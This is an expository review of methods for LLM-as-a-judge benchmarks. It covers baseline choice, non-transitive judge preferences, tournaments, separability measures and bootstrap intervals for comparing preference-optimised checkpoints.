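*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, March 2026) systematically tested baselines using 22 models that had both stored answers to Arena-Hard v2.0 and a rating on Chatbot Arena. Five open-weight judges each compared all 231 pairs of models on all 750 prompts, including the creative ones, for a total of 866,250 judgments.

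For each judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons to get a full ranking. They then took each of the 22 models in turn as the baseline and ranked the models using only the comparisons with it. They measured how well each of these rankings agreed with the full one using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The table gives some of the paper's results for individual baselines, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column gives the average share of informative prompts, which are those on which two tested models get different verdicts against the baseline.

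| Baseline | Tau with full ranking | Tau with human ranking | Informative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

Models of middling strength make the best baselines, and agreement with the full ranking falls as the baseline gets stronger or weaker. The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline for all five judges, whether the results were compared with the full ranking or the human one. The correlations are consistent with a count over 231 pairs of models. If they were calculated that way, the ranking based on o3 reverses the order of 21 pairs in the full ranking, and the one based on Gemma 3 27B reverses 5.

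A smaller experiment with 11 models on AlpacaEval gave a similar result. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, both mid-ranked, each gave a tau of 0.964 as the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently AlpacaEval 2's own baseline, gave 0.782, and the weak Falcon 40B gave 0.600.

Two of the paper's tables give different values for these correlations, so any quoted figure should identify its table. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau with the human ranking runs from 0.324 to 0.581 in the list of individual baselines and from 0.371 to 0.562 in the summary of all five judges. For the full ranking, the ranges are 0.818 to 0.957 and 0.844 to 0.983, respectively. The paper describes ranking models by average win rate and by Bradley-Terry strength, and the two tables may use different methods.

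Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that choosing a baseline matters as much as choosing a judge. When each judge compares all pairs, tau with the human ranking ranges from 0.333 for the worst judge to 0.514 for the best, a difference of 0.181. The best and worst baselines differ by 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. But there are 22 baselines and only five judges, and a larger group usually has a wider range. The standard deviation, a fairer measure, is about 0.07 across judges and 0.04 to 0.07 across baselines, so the two choices matter about equally. Much of the wider range among baselines comes from o3 alone.

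The human ranking is also a rather imprecise standard for testing baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking produced using only Qwen3 32B as the baseline matches human voters better (0.581) than the ranking from the full set of comparisons does (0.495). A single baseline provides less information than all 22 together, so its better score is probably luck. Agreement with the ranking from all the comparisons is a cleaner test of a baseline.

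Benchmark designers still often pick one of the strongest models available as the baseline. For *LaoBench*, Gao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) chose 500 open-ended prompts in Lao with a method like BenchBuilder's and compared every model with GPT-5-High, which also had some of the best results on their multiple-choice questions. They list the effect of a fixed baseline among their limitations and say that two judges reduce such problems. A second judge can offset the preferences of the first, but it can't help on prompts where GPT-5-High's answer is plainly better than every other model's.

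### How many prompts carry information

As a baseline, o3 does badly because it beats every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two models both lose to o3 on a prompt, those losses reveal little about which gave the better answer.

A middling baseline does better because models get different verdicts against it more often. Suppose the judge declares only wins and losses, and a share $p$ of the tested models beats the baseline on a given prompt. Two models drawn at random then get different verdicts with a probability of about $2p(1-p)$. This peaks at 50% when half the models beat the baseline and falls to 18% when only one in ten does. Arena-Hard's five verdicts allow higher rates because o3 might beat one model narrowly and another heavily, which is how 45.5% of prompts can still be informative with o3 as the baseline.

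Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many informative prompts are needed to tell two models apart with a sign test, which counts how often each model got the better verdict and ignores prompts where the verdicts were equal. They allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the better model wins a share $p$ of the informative prompts, the usual approximation for the number needed is

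$$n = \left(\frac{0.5 \times 1.645 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

For a split of 55% to 45%, this gives 617 informative prompts, as in their table. Dividing that number by the share of prompts that are informative gives the number of prompts the benchmark needs in total.

| Split of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as baseline | Total with o3 as baseline |
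|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60–40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65–35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70–30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75–25 | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, too few to detect the smallest difference with either baseline. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test makes better use of the data than the sign test because it also uses the size of the difference on each prompt. In a simulation with 54% informative prompts, it needed 930 prompts and the sign test needed 1,143, both more than the benchmark has.

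The percentages in the first column are shares of the prompts on which two models get different verdicts, not win rates. With o3 as the baseline, the two models get equal verdicts on 55% of all prompts, so a 55–45 split means that one does better on about 25% of all prompts and the other on about 20%. The gap in win rate would be 4.5 points if every difference were between a win and a loss, and about half that if every difference were between a tie and a loss. Published leads are often about this size, at two to five points.

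The table is also somewhat optimistic because its figures apply only if the researcher has decided in advance which model should be better. Otherwise, the researcher must test for a difference in either direction, and the same formula gives 783 informative prompts instead of 617.

The figures of 61% and 45% are also averages over pairs of very different models. Two DPO variants from one SFT model write more similar answers, so they probably get the same verdict more often. If their verdicts differ on only 100 of 500 prompts, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the split is about 62–38 or wider. Some of those 100 differences will be accidents, since Yorke's judge changed the outcome on about a fifth of prompts between otherwise identical runs.

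A baseline is "middling" relative to the models under test. For the 22 models in the study, o3-mini was one of the best baselines, which supports its use for the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. For eight-billion-parameter checkpoints, most of which win only a few percent of comparisons against o3-mini, it has the same drawback that o3 had in the study. A baseline about as strong as the checkpoints would give more informative prompts.

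Finding such a baseline requires only a small test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated each candidate's share of informative prompts from ten random prompts and a few models. With at least three models, their estimates had a correlation above 0.86 with the shares on the full benchmark, and with eight models it was above 0.91. The small samples were also reliable for identifying the least informative candidates. They recommend reporting the share of informative prompts along with the results.

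### When preferences form a circle

Comparing two models through a third assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval. The judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, each gave a probability for every pair of answers twice in each order. Xu and colleagues averaged the four values and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

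The table gives the share of prompts on which the verdicts on three models were not transitive. The middle column gives this share without the tie rule.

| Models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% |
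| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 (all close) | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% |

With the better judge, violations are most common when all three models are close, as DPO variants usually are. But the tie rule produces most of these violations. If the judge finds A equal to B and B equal to C, but slightly prefers A to C, Xu and colleagues count a violation. A judge that overlooks very small differences would give these verdicts. Without ties, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates also fall from over 20% to 2% or less.

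Sensitivity to the order of the answers accounts for nearly all the rest. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on the three close models violated transitivity on 68 prompts, and on 67 of these, reversing the order changed at least one preference. The other was the only violation among the 217 prompts where order made no difference. For these three models, only that one prompt supports Xu and colleagues' conclusion that judges also have inconsistent standards of their own.

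Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before its verdict raised the number of prompts with violations from 68 to 153, even though its verdicts depended less on order. The number was 144 when the judge could also declare ties. Arena-Hard's judge reasons and can declare ties, so its violation rates may be higher than those measured with AlpacaEval's one-token verdicts. Giving the judge a checklist for each prompt, without asking it to reason, reduced the number slightly, from 68 to 64.

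Across the whole benchmark, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. However, win rates against a third model did not exactly predict the results of direct comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of their direct comparisons, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. A researcher using Claude 3 Opus as the baseline would have inferred that GPT-4 Turbo beats GPT-4o in about 55% of comparisons. This error of about five percentage points is larger than the lead that Arena-Hard implies for SimPO over DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

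Xu and colleagues also ranked the models 20 times, with each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on the places of 61% of models on average. These figures may overstate the problem, because models of nearly equal strength change places easily.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges violate transitivity on individual prompts, but reply that averaging hundreds of verdicts cancels much of the inconsistency. The absence of circles in Xu and colleagues' overall results supports this, as does the close agreement between most single-baseline rankings and the full one. Averaging works well when errors point in different directions on different prompts, but it does not help when models have different specialities. Suppose the judge ranks A above B above C on coding prompts, B above C above A on mathematics, and C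 above A above B on writing. Each ranking is consistent, but if the three subjects are equally common, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two-thirds of prompts. Adding more prompts of the same kinds would not remove the circle. Variants trained from the same SFT model on the same data probably have similar specialities, so this should affect them less than it affects models from different companies.

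### Tournaments

Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into ratings, so that no single opponent determines the ranking. The table gives Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings and Chatbot Arena's style-controlled human ranking. Tau also determines how many of the 190 model pairs are reversed.

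| Method | Without length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, one baseline | 0.632 (35 reversed) | 0.821 (17 reversed) |
| Round-robin tournament | 0.684 (30 reversed) | 0.863 (13 reversed) |

Length control corrects seventeen or eighteen pairs, compared with four or five for the tournament. It is the better choice for a researcher who can make only one improvement, and it requires no further judgments. A tournament among 20 models requires comparing 190 model pairs instead of 19.

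Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM) is a version of the tournament that needs fewer comparisons. It borrows the chess practice of pairing players with similar results. A new model is first compared with a randomly chosen model that already has a rating. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives the new model a provisional strength, and its next opponent is the model closest to that strength that it has not yet faced. These two steps repeat until the new model has faced about $\log_2 M$ opponents, where $M$ is the number of rated models. With 20 rated models, this means five opponents. In Xu and colleagues' tests, SWIM's rankings agreed with the human ranking almost exactly as well as the full tournament's did. SWIM also avoids most of the floor and ceiling problem, because after the first round the new model mainly faces models of about its own strength.

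A Bradley-Terry fit finds the single set of strengths that best matches all the results, but it doesn't make inconsistent preferences consistent. A model's rating therefore still depends on which opponents took part.

### Ratings against several opponents

Kargi and Salinas extend this idea by trying to predict the rating that human voters would give a model. They sampled about 25,000 comparisons among 55 models from published Chatbot Arena conversations, so each model appears about 900 times against various opponents. A judge then scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, with the answers shown in both orders.

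Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each judge's wins, ties and losses ranked the models well. Across eight judges, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was between 0.87 and 0.98. The distances between models were much less accurate, with average errors of 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points. The ratings tended to exaggerate these distances by placing strong models too high and weak ones too low.

Kargi and Salinas trace this mainly to the information lost when a program turns marks into wins. An answer that wins 9 to 8 counts as much as one that wins 8 to 2. They instead turn the difference in marks into a probability, as JudgeArena does, and fit the steepness of that conversion to human votes. A narrow win then adds only a little more than a tie. With these probabilities, the average error for models left out of the fitting fell to 17.9 Elo points.

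That is accurate enough to place a new model among well-known ones, but too coarse for many comparisons between training methods. A difference of 17.9 points corresponds to a win rate of about 52.6% in a direct comparison. SimPO's implied lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is about 94 points for the Mistral base model but only 9 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge that overrates one of two similar checkpoints probably overrates the other, so errors common to both would partly cancel, but the reported average doesn't show how often that happens.

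Using several opponents is most useful when the tested models vary widely in strength. A small SFT model may lose to a strong baseline on almost every prompt but still win a useful share of comparisons with models of its own size, while a much-improved checkpoint can be tested against stronger opponents on the same scale. However, each extra opponent requires another full set of judgments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that baselines still need to be chosen well when there are several. A single baseline picked at random had an average tau of 0.92 with the full ranking, compared with 0.82 for o3, and adding more random baselines raised tau by less than that difference.

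### Comparing a method with its rival

Many papers on preference optimisation ask only whether a new method is better than DPO or a particular variant of it, so they don't need a ranking. For this case, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against an outside baseline and recommend comparing each rival directly with the new checkpoint. The results then support conclusions about how the new method compares with each rival, but not about how the rivals compare with each other.

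Comparing two checkpoints with each other is more direct than testing each against an outside baseline, and it takes one set of judgments instead of two. With three checkpoints, both approaches take three sets. With four or more, comparing every pair takes more sets than using an outside baseline, but a researcher can test only the pairs that matter, such as the new method against DPO and the full method against a version that needs fewer resources.

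In a direct comparison of two checkpoints, every verdict other than a tie is informative. A 55–45 split requires 617 informative prompts, or about 757 prompts in total if the judge declares ties on 18.5% of them, the rate Yorke measured for two closely matched models. With o3-mini as the baseline, the sign test needs 1,012 prompts for the same split, and the judge has to assess each one once per checkpoint. The reduction from comparing directly may be smaller in practice, because very similar checkpoints could tie more often, and a given difference in quality need not produce the same split in both kinds of test.

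Direct comparisons are harder to judge reliably because the order of the answers affects the verdict more when the answers are similar, as Feng and colleagues found. Showing the judge both orders is therefore even more important than with an outside baseline, and length needs the same attention as before.

A direct win rate cannot be compared with the scores in earlier papers. To make that comparison possible, a researcher can also run the standard benchmark once for each checkpoint, with the official baseline, while still basing the claim about the two methods on the direct win rate. If the two tests disagree, the prompts where they differ are worth reading, because either the judge was inconsistent or the new method's advantage appears only against certain opponents.

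## Measuring how well a benchmark separates models

Before using a benchmark to compare training methods, a researcher can test it by scoring models that human voters have already ranked and counting the pairs it separates. LMSYS proposed measures for this when it launched Arena-Hard in April 2024, and expected the benchmark to help developers tell their own checkpoints apart. However, the models LMSYS tested differed far more than two such checkpoints usually do.

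### Three measures on four invented models

Separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap, needs no reference ranking, so it cannot show whether the models are in the right order. (LMSYS gets the intervals by bootstrap.)

Agreement with confidence measures whether a benchmark orders models the same way as a reference ranking, here Chatbot Arena's. It covers only the pairs of models that the reference ranking separates. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark separates it in the same order as the reference, −1 if it does so in the opposite order, and 0 if the benchmark's confidence intervals for the two models overlap. The result is the average over these pairs.

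The pair rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecast of the human ranking. Each model's bootstrapped scores define a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors are independent, the forecast probability that model $i$ is better than model $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right), \qquad \text{Brier} = \text{average of } (p_{ij}-o_{ij})^2 \text{ over all pairs}.$$

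Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $o_{ij}$ is 1 if the human ranking places $i$ above $j$ and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0, and forecasting 50% for every pair scores 0.25. A confident but wrong forecast scores almost 1 on its pair.

Suppose human voters rank four models in the order A, B, C, D and clearly separate every pair except A and B. A benchmark gives the models 40%, 37%, 30% and 35%, each with a standard error of one point, so each 95% interval extends about two points either way. The last column shows the forecasts for standard errors of three points.

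| Pair | Lead in points | Separated? | Agreement | Forecast | Forecast with larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | no | not counted | 98% | 76% |
| A over C | 10 | yes | +1 | 100% | 99% |
| A over D | 5 | yes | +1 | 100% | 88% |
| B over C | 7 | yes | +1 | 100% | 95% |
| B over D | 2 | no | 0 | 92% | 68% |
| C over D | −5 | yes | −1 | 0% | 12% |

The benchmark separates four of the six pairs, or 67%. Its agreement is 2 out of 5, or 40%, and its Brier score is 0.17, nearly all of which comes from C and D. With the larger errors, all the intervals overlap, so separability and agreement both fall to zero. But the Brier score improves slightly, to 0.16, because the forecast for C and D gives a lower probability to the wrong order.

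### Why rank correlation hides the problem

The Spearman correlation with the human ranking is 0.8 in both versions of this example because it depends only on the order of the scores, not their uncertainty. For MT-Bench, a real benchmark, Li and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 89.9% with Chatbot Arena (LMSYS's earlier figure was 91.3%), yet it separated only 22.6% of model pairs.

Rank correlation also drops very little when a benchmark puts neighbouring models in the wrong order. If a benchmark ranks twenty models but swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, it gets all ten of these pairs wrong and still has a Spearman correlation of 98.5%. Two variants of DPO are likely to be neighbours in such a ranking.

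### The 2024 results as counts of pairs

LMSYS tested the benchmarks on twenty models, which form 190 pairs.

| Benchmark | Pairs separated | Agreement with confidence | Spearman correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 166 (87.4%) | 89.1% | 94.1% | 0.07 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 158 (83.2%) | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.11 |
| MT-Bench | 43 (22.6%) | 26.1% | 91.3% | 0.09 |

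Human votes on Chatbot Arena separated 163 pairs of models, three fewer than Arena-Hard, so some of Arena-Hard's confident rankings had no equally confident human ranking for comparison.

The agreement percentages fit a count over 165 pairs, close to that 163. If so, MT-Bench's 26.1% is 43 pairs, which means that it agreed with the voters on every pair it separated. Its weakness was leaving the other 147 pairs undecided. This also explains why its Brier score is better than AlpacaEval 2's, even though AlpacaEval 2 separated almost four times as many pairs. LMSYS found MT-Bench underconfident, and the Brier score penalises underconfidence less than confident mistakes.

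For comparison, LMSYS also forecast the full human ranking from a random sample of 20,000 human votes on the same models. This forecast had a Brier score of 0.08, so Arena-Hard predicted the ranking about as well as 20,000 votes did.

Most of the pairs that Arena-Hard failed to separate are models with similar scores. Six of the twenty models score between 22.8% and 24.8%, and their intervals all overlap. Pairs among these six make up 15 of the 24 that were not separated. LMSYS's full leaderboard has 36 models, and its published intervals separate only 9 of the 35 pairs that are adjacent in the ranking.

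### Other prompts and newer models

In *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) built a set of 1,573 prompts spread fairly evenly over 14 categories, including law, medicine, finance and eight languages other than English. They used GPT-4o as both judge and baseline, and compared ten models, which make 45 pairs. Chatbot Arena separated all 45, so the published percentages convert directly into counts of correctly ordered and reversed pairs.

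| Prompt set | Separated | Same order as voters | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju and colleagues | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 36 | 35 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 33 | 31 | 2 |

The new set separates only two more pairs of models than Arena-Hard, and it has three times as many prompts, which by itself narrows the intervals. But the number of prompts had little effect for these ten models. The win rates still separated 31 to 35 pairs within single categories, most of which have about 100 prompts.

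Raju and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.187 for Arena-Hard, against 0.915 for their own set. If the agreement figures are correct, 0.187 is too low. Arena-Hard put at least 35 of the 45 pairs in the voters' order, and a ranking of ten models with at most ten reversed pairs has a Spearman correlation of at least 0.39.

Their results also show that separability depends on how researchers compute the intervals. When they calculated Elo ratings instead of win rates from the same verdicts, separability within categories fell from 69–78% to 51–67%. This may be because the Elo intervals included uncertainty shared by all the models, which widens every interval but cancels out in a comparison between two models.

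Two recent benchmarks in other fields show the same contrast between all pairs of models and closely matched pairs, though neither uses a win rate against a baseline. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests coding agents on 280 chains of tasks, and *AusClinBench* (2026) tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy with about 136 questions.

| Benchmark | All pairs separated | Close group | Pairs separated within it |
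|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 166 of 190 | six models, 22.8–24.8% | 0 of 15 |
| BOBA | 26 of 45 | seven models, 45.4–51.8% | 2 of 21 |
| AusClinBench | 155 of 378 | top five models served through an API, 82.2–92.7% | 0 of 10 |

*BOBA* compares leaderboards by how well they separate neighbouring models, the top five from one another, and the leader from the rest. It does not use the raw count of separated pairs because leaderboards list different numbers of models.

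In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, the average single-baseline ranking on Arena-Hard v2.0 had a Kendall's tau of 0.48 with the human ranking, which means that about 60 of its 231 model pairs were in the wrong order. Comparing every model with every other still left about 58 pairs reversed, so the choice of baseline was not the main cause. The models may be closer together than those of 2024, and the human ranking was not limited to hard prompts. Yorke scored GPT-4.1 mini at 48.0% under the benchmark's own rules, with a 90% interval from 46.3% to 50.3%. Several of its neighbours on the leaderboard are within about two points of one another, which is too close for intervals of this width to separate them.

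### From twenty models to two checkpoints

The twenty models in LMSYS's test scored from 8.6% (Vicuna-33B) to 82.6% (GPT-4 Turbo), with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Llama-2-70B-chat had the second-lowest score, 11.6%. A simple calculation shows how much of the 87.4% is due to that spread. It assumes that true scores are normally distributed, that each measured score has a standard error of one point, and that a pair counts as separated when its measured scores differ by more than four points.

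| Standard deviation of true scores | Expected separability |
|---|---|
| 18 points | 88% |
| 5 points | 58% |
| 2 points | 21% |
| 1 point | 5% |

The top row almost reproduces the published figure. The benchmark is equally precise in every row, and only the models change. If the variants in a paper differ by a few points, a researcher should expect Arena-Hard to separate perhaps a fifth of the pairs, not seven-eighths. (Arena-Hard's intervals are narrower at low win rates, so weak checkpoints may do somewhat better.)

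Bias in the judge can also raise separability. If a judge consistently favours long answers, the benchmark will confidently separate a model that writes long answers from one that writes short answers, whatever their content. When LMSYS instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 23.2% to 29.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 28.0% to 40.8% with Claude 3 Opus. With intervals of about two points either way, the benchmark would have separated the scores with and without the instruction under both judges, even though they came from the same model. The same error could affect a comparison of DPO variants.

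A judge can separate many pairs of models and still rank some of them wrongly. When Raju and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge instead of GPT-4o, Llama also separated 38 pairs, but it ranked 4 of them in the opposite order to the voters. Claude 3 Opus had the same weakness as a judge on Arena-Hard, where its Brier score was 0.17, worse than GPT-4 Turbo's 0.07.

Separability understates what a benchmark can detect in one way. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores differ by more than $1.96(\sigma_i+\sigma_j)$, but a standard test of the difference requires only $1.96\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$. With standard errors of one point, these thresholds are 3.9 and 2.8 points. In the invented example, A's 3-point lead over B would be statistically significant even though the intervals overlap. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) also warns that checking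 for overlap is not a formal test and may miss small but significant differences.

The overlap rule's strictness is useful on a large leaderboard, where hundreds of comparisons would otherwise produce many false alarms. *AusClinBench* also tested its 378 pairs question by question with a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. This separated 154 pairs, one fewer than interval overlap did. In *BOBA*, the same correction reduced the number of separated pairs from 26 to 17. A researcher who planned a single comparison between a new method and DPO needs no such correction, so the overlap rule is too strict for that purpose.

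The intervals also don't account for both models answering the same prompts. When two models tend to do badly on the same prompts, much of the uncertainty in their scores is shared and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which scores coding agents on 100 tasks, reports that comparing models task by task is much more precise than its overlapping intervals suggest. These paired comparisons divide its models into four tiers but cannot separate the top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus leads by 3.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +9.7.

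### A study of sibling checkpoints

To measure how well a benchmark separates the kind of models that method papers compare, a researcher could train one SFT model with five preference-optimisation methods, using four random seeds for each. The twenty checkpoints would again form 190 pairs, 160 between different methods and 30 between runs of the same method. The 30 pairs would show how often the benchmark separates checkpoints that differ only in their random seed. If it does not separate the other 160 more often, its results give no evidence that the methods differ.

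Chatbot Arena is unlikely to have votes on such checkpoints, so calculating agreement and Brier scores would require new human comparisons. A cheaper option is to train checkpoints with an expected order of quality. If the researcher swaps the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the training pairs, the checkpoints should get steadily worse, and the benchmark should rank them in that order. At LMSYS's estimate of $25 per model, judging twenty checkpoints would cost about $500, probably much less than collecting the human comparisons.

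Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used a design similar to this one, but with an answer key instead of a judge. Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters with plain DPO and 19 other preference-optimisation losses, using five seeds for each, and scored the 100 checkpoints on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After a correction for 19 comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. The study therefore separated one of the 19 pairs, or 5%.

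Even that one result may reflect the settings, because Li used $\beta = 0.1$ throughout, whereas the SimPO paper used values between 2.0 and 2.5. The larger experiment may also have missed other differences, because plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. Li later found a software fault that had kept the seed from affecting training, and reran five methods with three seeds each. In those runs DPO's standard deviation was only 0.6 points, and IPO led it by 3.2 points.

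The spread in scores depended even more on the task than on the loss. Five training methods, including ordinary supervised training and online reinforcement learning, spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, whose training problems had supplied the preference pairs. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, they spanned 0.54 points, less than the standard error of a single score. Model size also mattered. At seven billion parameters, SimPO came first on GSM8K, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Measuring how well a benchmark separates sibling checkpoints would therefore require testing models of their size on prompts like those in the benchmark.

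## Deciding whether two methods differ

Suppose a researcher trains two copies of an SFT model, one with a new method and one with DPO, and they get win rates of 43.0% and 38.2% on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. Before calling the new method better, the researcher needs to know how likely a 4.8-point gap would be if the two methods were equally good. That depends on what would change if someone repeated the whole experiment.

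### Five sources of variation

A bootstrap interval comes from redrawing the test data, so it can reflect only some of the things that vary.

| Source | What could change on a repeat | Does redrawing the prompts capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | another 500 prompts of the same kind | yes |
| Sampled answers | the wording of each answer | yes |
| Judge runs | the verdict on the same two answers | yes, if errors on different prompts are unrelated |
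| Training seed | the order of the training data and other random choices | no |
| Tuning | the settings the researcher picks for each method | no |

Resampling prompts captures noise in answers and verdicts because each prompt's result already contains one random answer and one random judging error. On Arena-Hard v0.1, answers should vary little, since LMArena's standard configuration generates a single answer per prompt at temperature zero. Resampling one checkpoint's verdicts cannot measure how another training run would have scored, because a lucky seed or a well-chosen learning rate can raise a checkpoint's results on all prompts together.

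The choice of prompts is a source of variation even when every paper uses the same 500. A claim that a method improves answers to demanding requests also covers requests outside the benchmark, and a different 500 prompts would have given a different gap between the methods. The choice would add no uncertainty if a researcher wanted to know only which checkpoint does better on those 500.

### What the bootstrap redraws

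The simplest interval treats each prompt as one win or one loss. The standard error of a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a win rate of 43% on 500 prompts, this gives ±4.3 points. Papers that use Arena-Hard often report intervals less than half as wide. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a win rate of 42.9% with an interval from 41.1% to 44.6%.

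Such intervals come from a bootstrap. The program draws a new dataset of the same size from the observed one, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes the score, repeats both steps many times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. The width of that range depends on what counts as one item.

Li and colleagues describe their procedure for Arena-Hard as "bootstrapping the comparisons". The v0.1 scoring code writes one row for each tie or slight preference and three identical rows for each strong preference, then resamples the rows individually. It therefore treats the two verdicts on the same pair of answers, one for each order of presentation, as independent, and counts the three copies of a strong verdict as three separate pieces of evidence.

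The table shows the effect for a win rate of 43%, assuming that 600 of the 1,000 verdicts are strong, 400 are slight, and both kinds are equally likely to be wins.

| How the calculation counts the verdicts | Independent items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One win or loss per prompt | 500 | ±4.3 |
| Two unrelated verdicts per prompt, equally weighted | 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| Rows, with three for each strong verdict | 2,200 | ±2.1 |
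| Whole verdicts, with weights of 3 and 1 | 834 | ±3.4 |
| Whole prompts, if the two orders always agree | 417 | ±4.8 |

The last two counts use the formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Extra weight on some verdicts makes the score depend more on fewer of them, so it should widen the interval, but redrawing rows narrows it. The correct interval lies between those in the last two lines of the table, depending on how often the two orders agree.

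Ties and split verdicts legitimately narrow the interval, because a prompt that counts as half a win is never far from the average. But if the two orders gave opposite verdicts on a fifth of the prompts, the simple interval would shrink only from ±4.3 points to ±3.9, far too little to explain ±1.8.

In this example, redrawing rows makes the standard error 38% to 56% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing that found typical reported standard errors are also too small, by 40% to 60%.

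The number of bootstrap rounds also matters. Li and colleagues used 100, so each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme scores. LMArena's documentation shows two bootstrap runs for several models whose scores did not change between them. The interval for Mistral Large is 4.7 points wide in one run and 5.7 in the other, and that for GPT-4-0613 is 5.2 and 4.3. Several thousand rounds would remove this noise with little extra computation, because the judge does not have to run again.

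AlpacaEval 2 has one verdict per prompt, so its usual standard error already treats prompts as the items. Chen and colleagues label it "STD" and report 1.8 points for both DPO and their own method. It must be a standard error, because the standard deviation of the verdicts can be as high as 50 points, and $50/\sqrt{805}$ is about 1.8. Their table therefore implies an interval of ±3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and prints one of about ±1.8 on Arena-Hard's 500. Much of this difference may come from how the two programs count, so it isn't good evidence that Arena-Hard is twice as precise.

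Correcting for style adds uncertainty, because the regression has to estimate the style effects from the same verdicts. On LMArena's leaderboard, style control widens the interval for GPT-4o-mini from about ±2.2 points to ±3.2, and the one for Yi-Lightning from ±1.6 to ±3.0. Part of the increase occurs because both scores move closer to 50%, where win rates vary most. A bootstrap of a corrected score has to refit the regression in every round, because reusing the original coefficients leaves out the uncertainty in the style effects.

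### Prompts that belong together

Redrawing single prompts can also make results look more certain than they are. Arena-Hard v0.1 has two prompts from each of its 250 topics, and a checkpoint that is good at one database question is probably good at the other. Redrawing whole topics, with both prompts kept together, accounts for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly redraws whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

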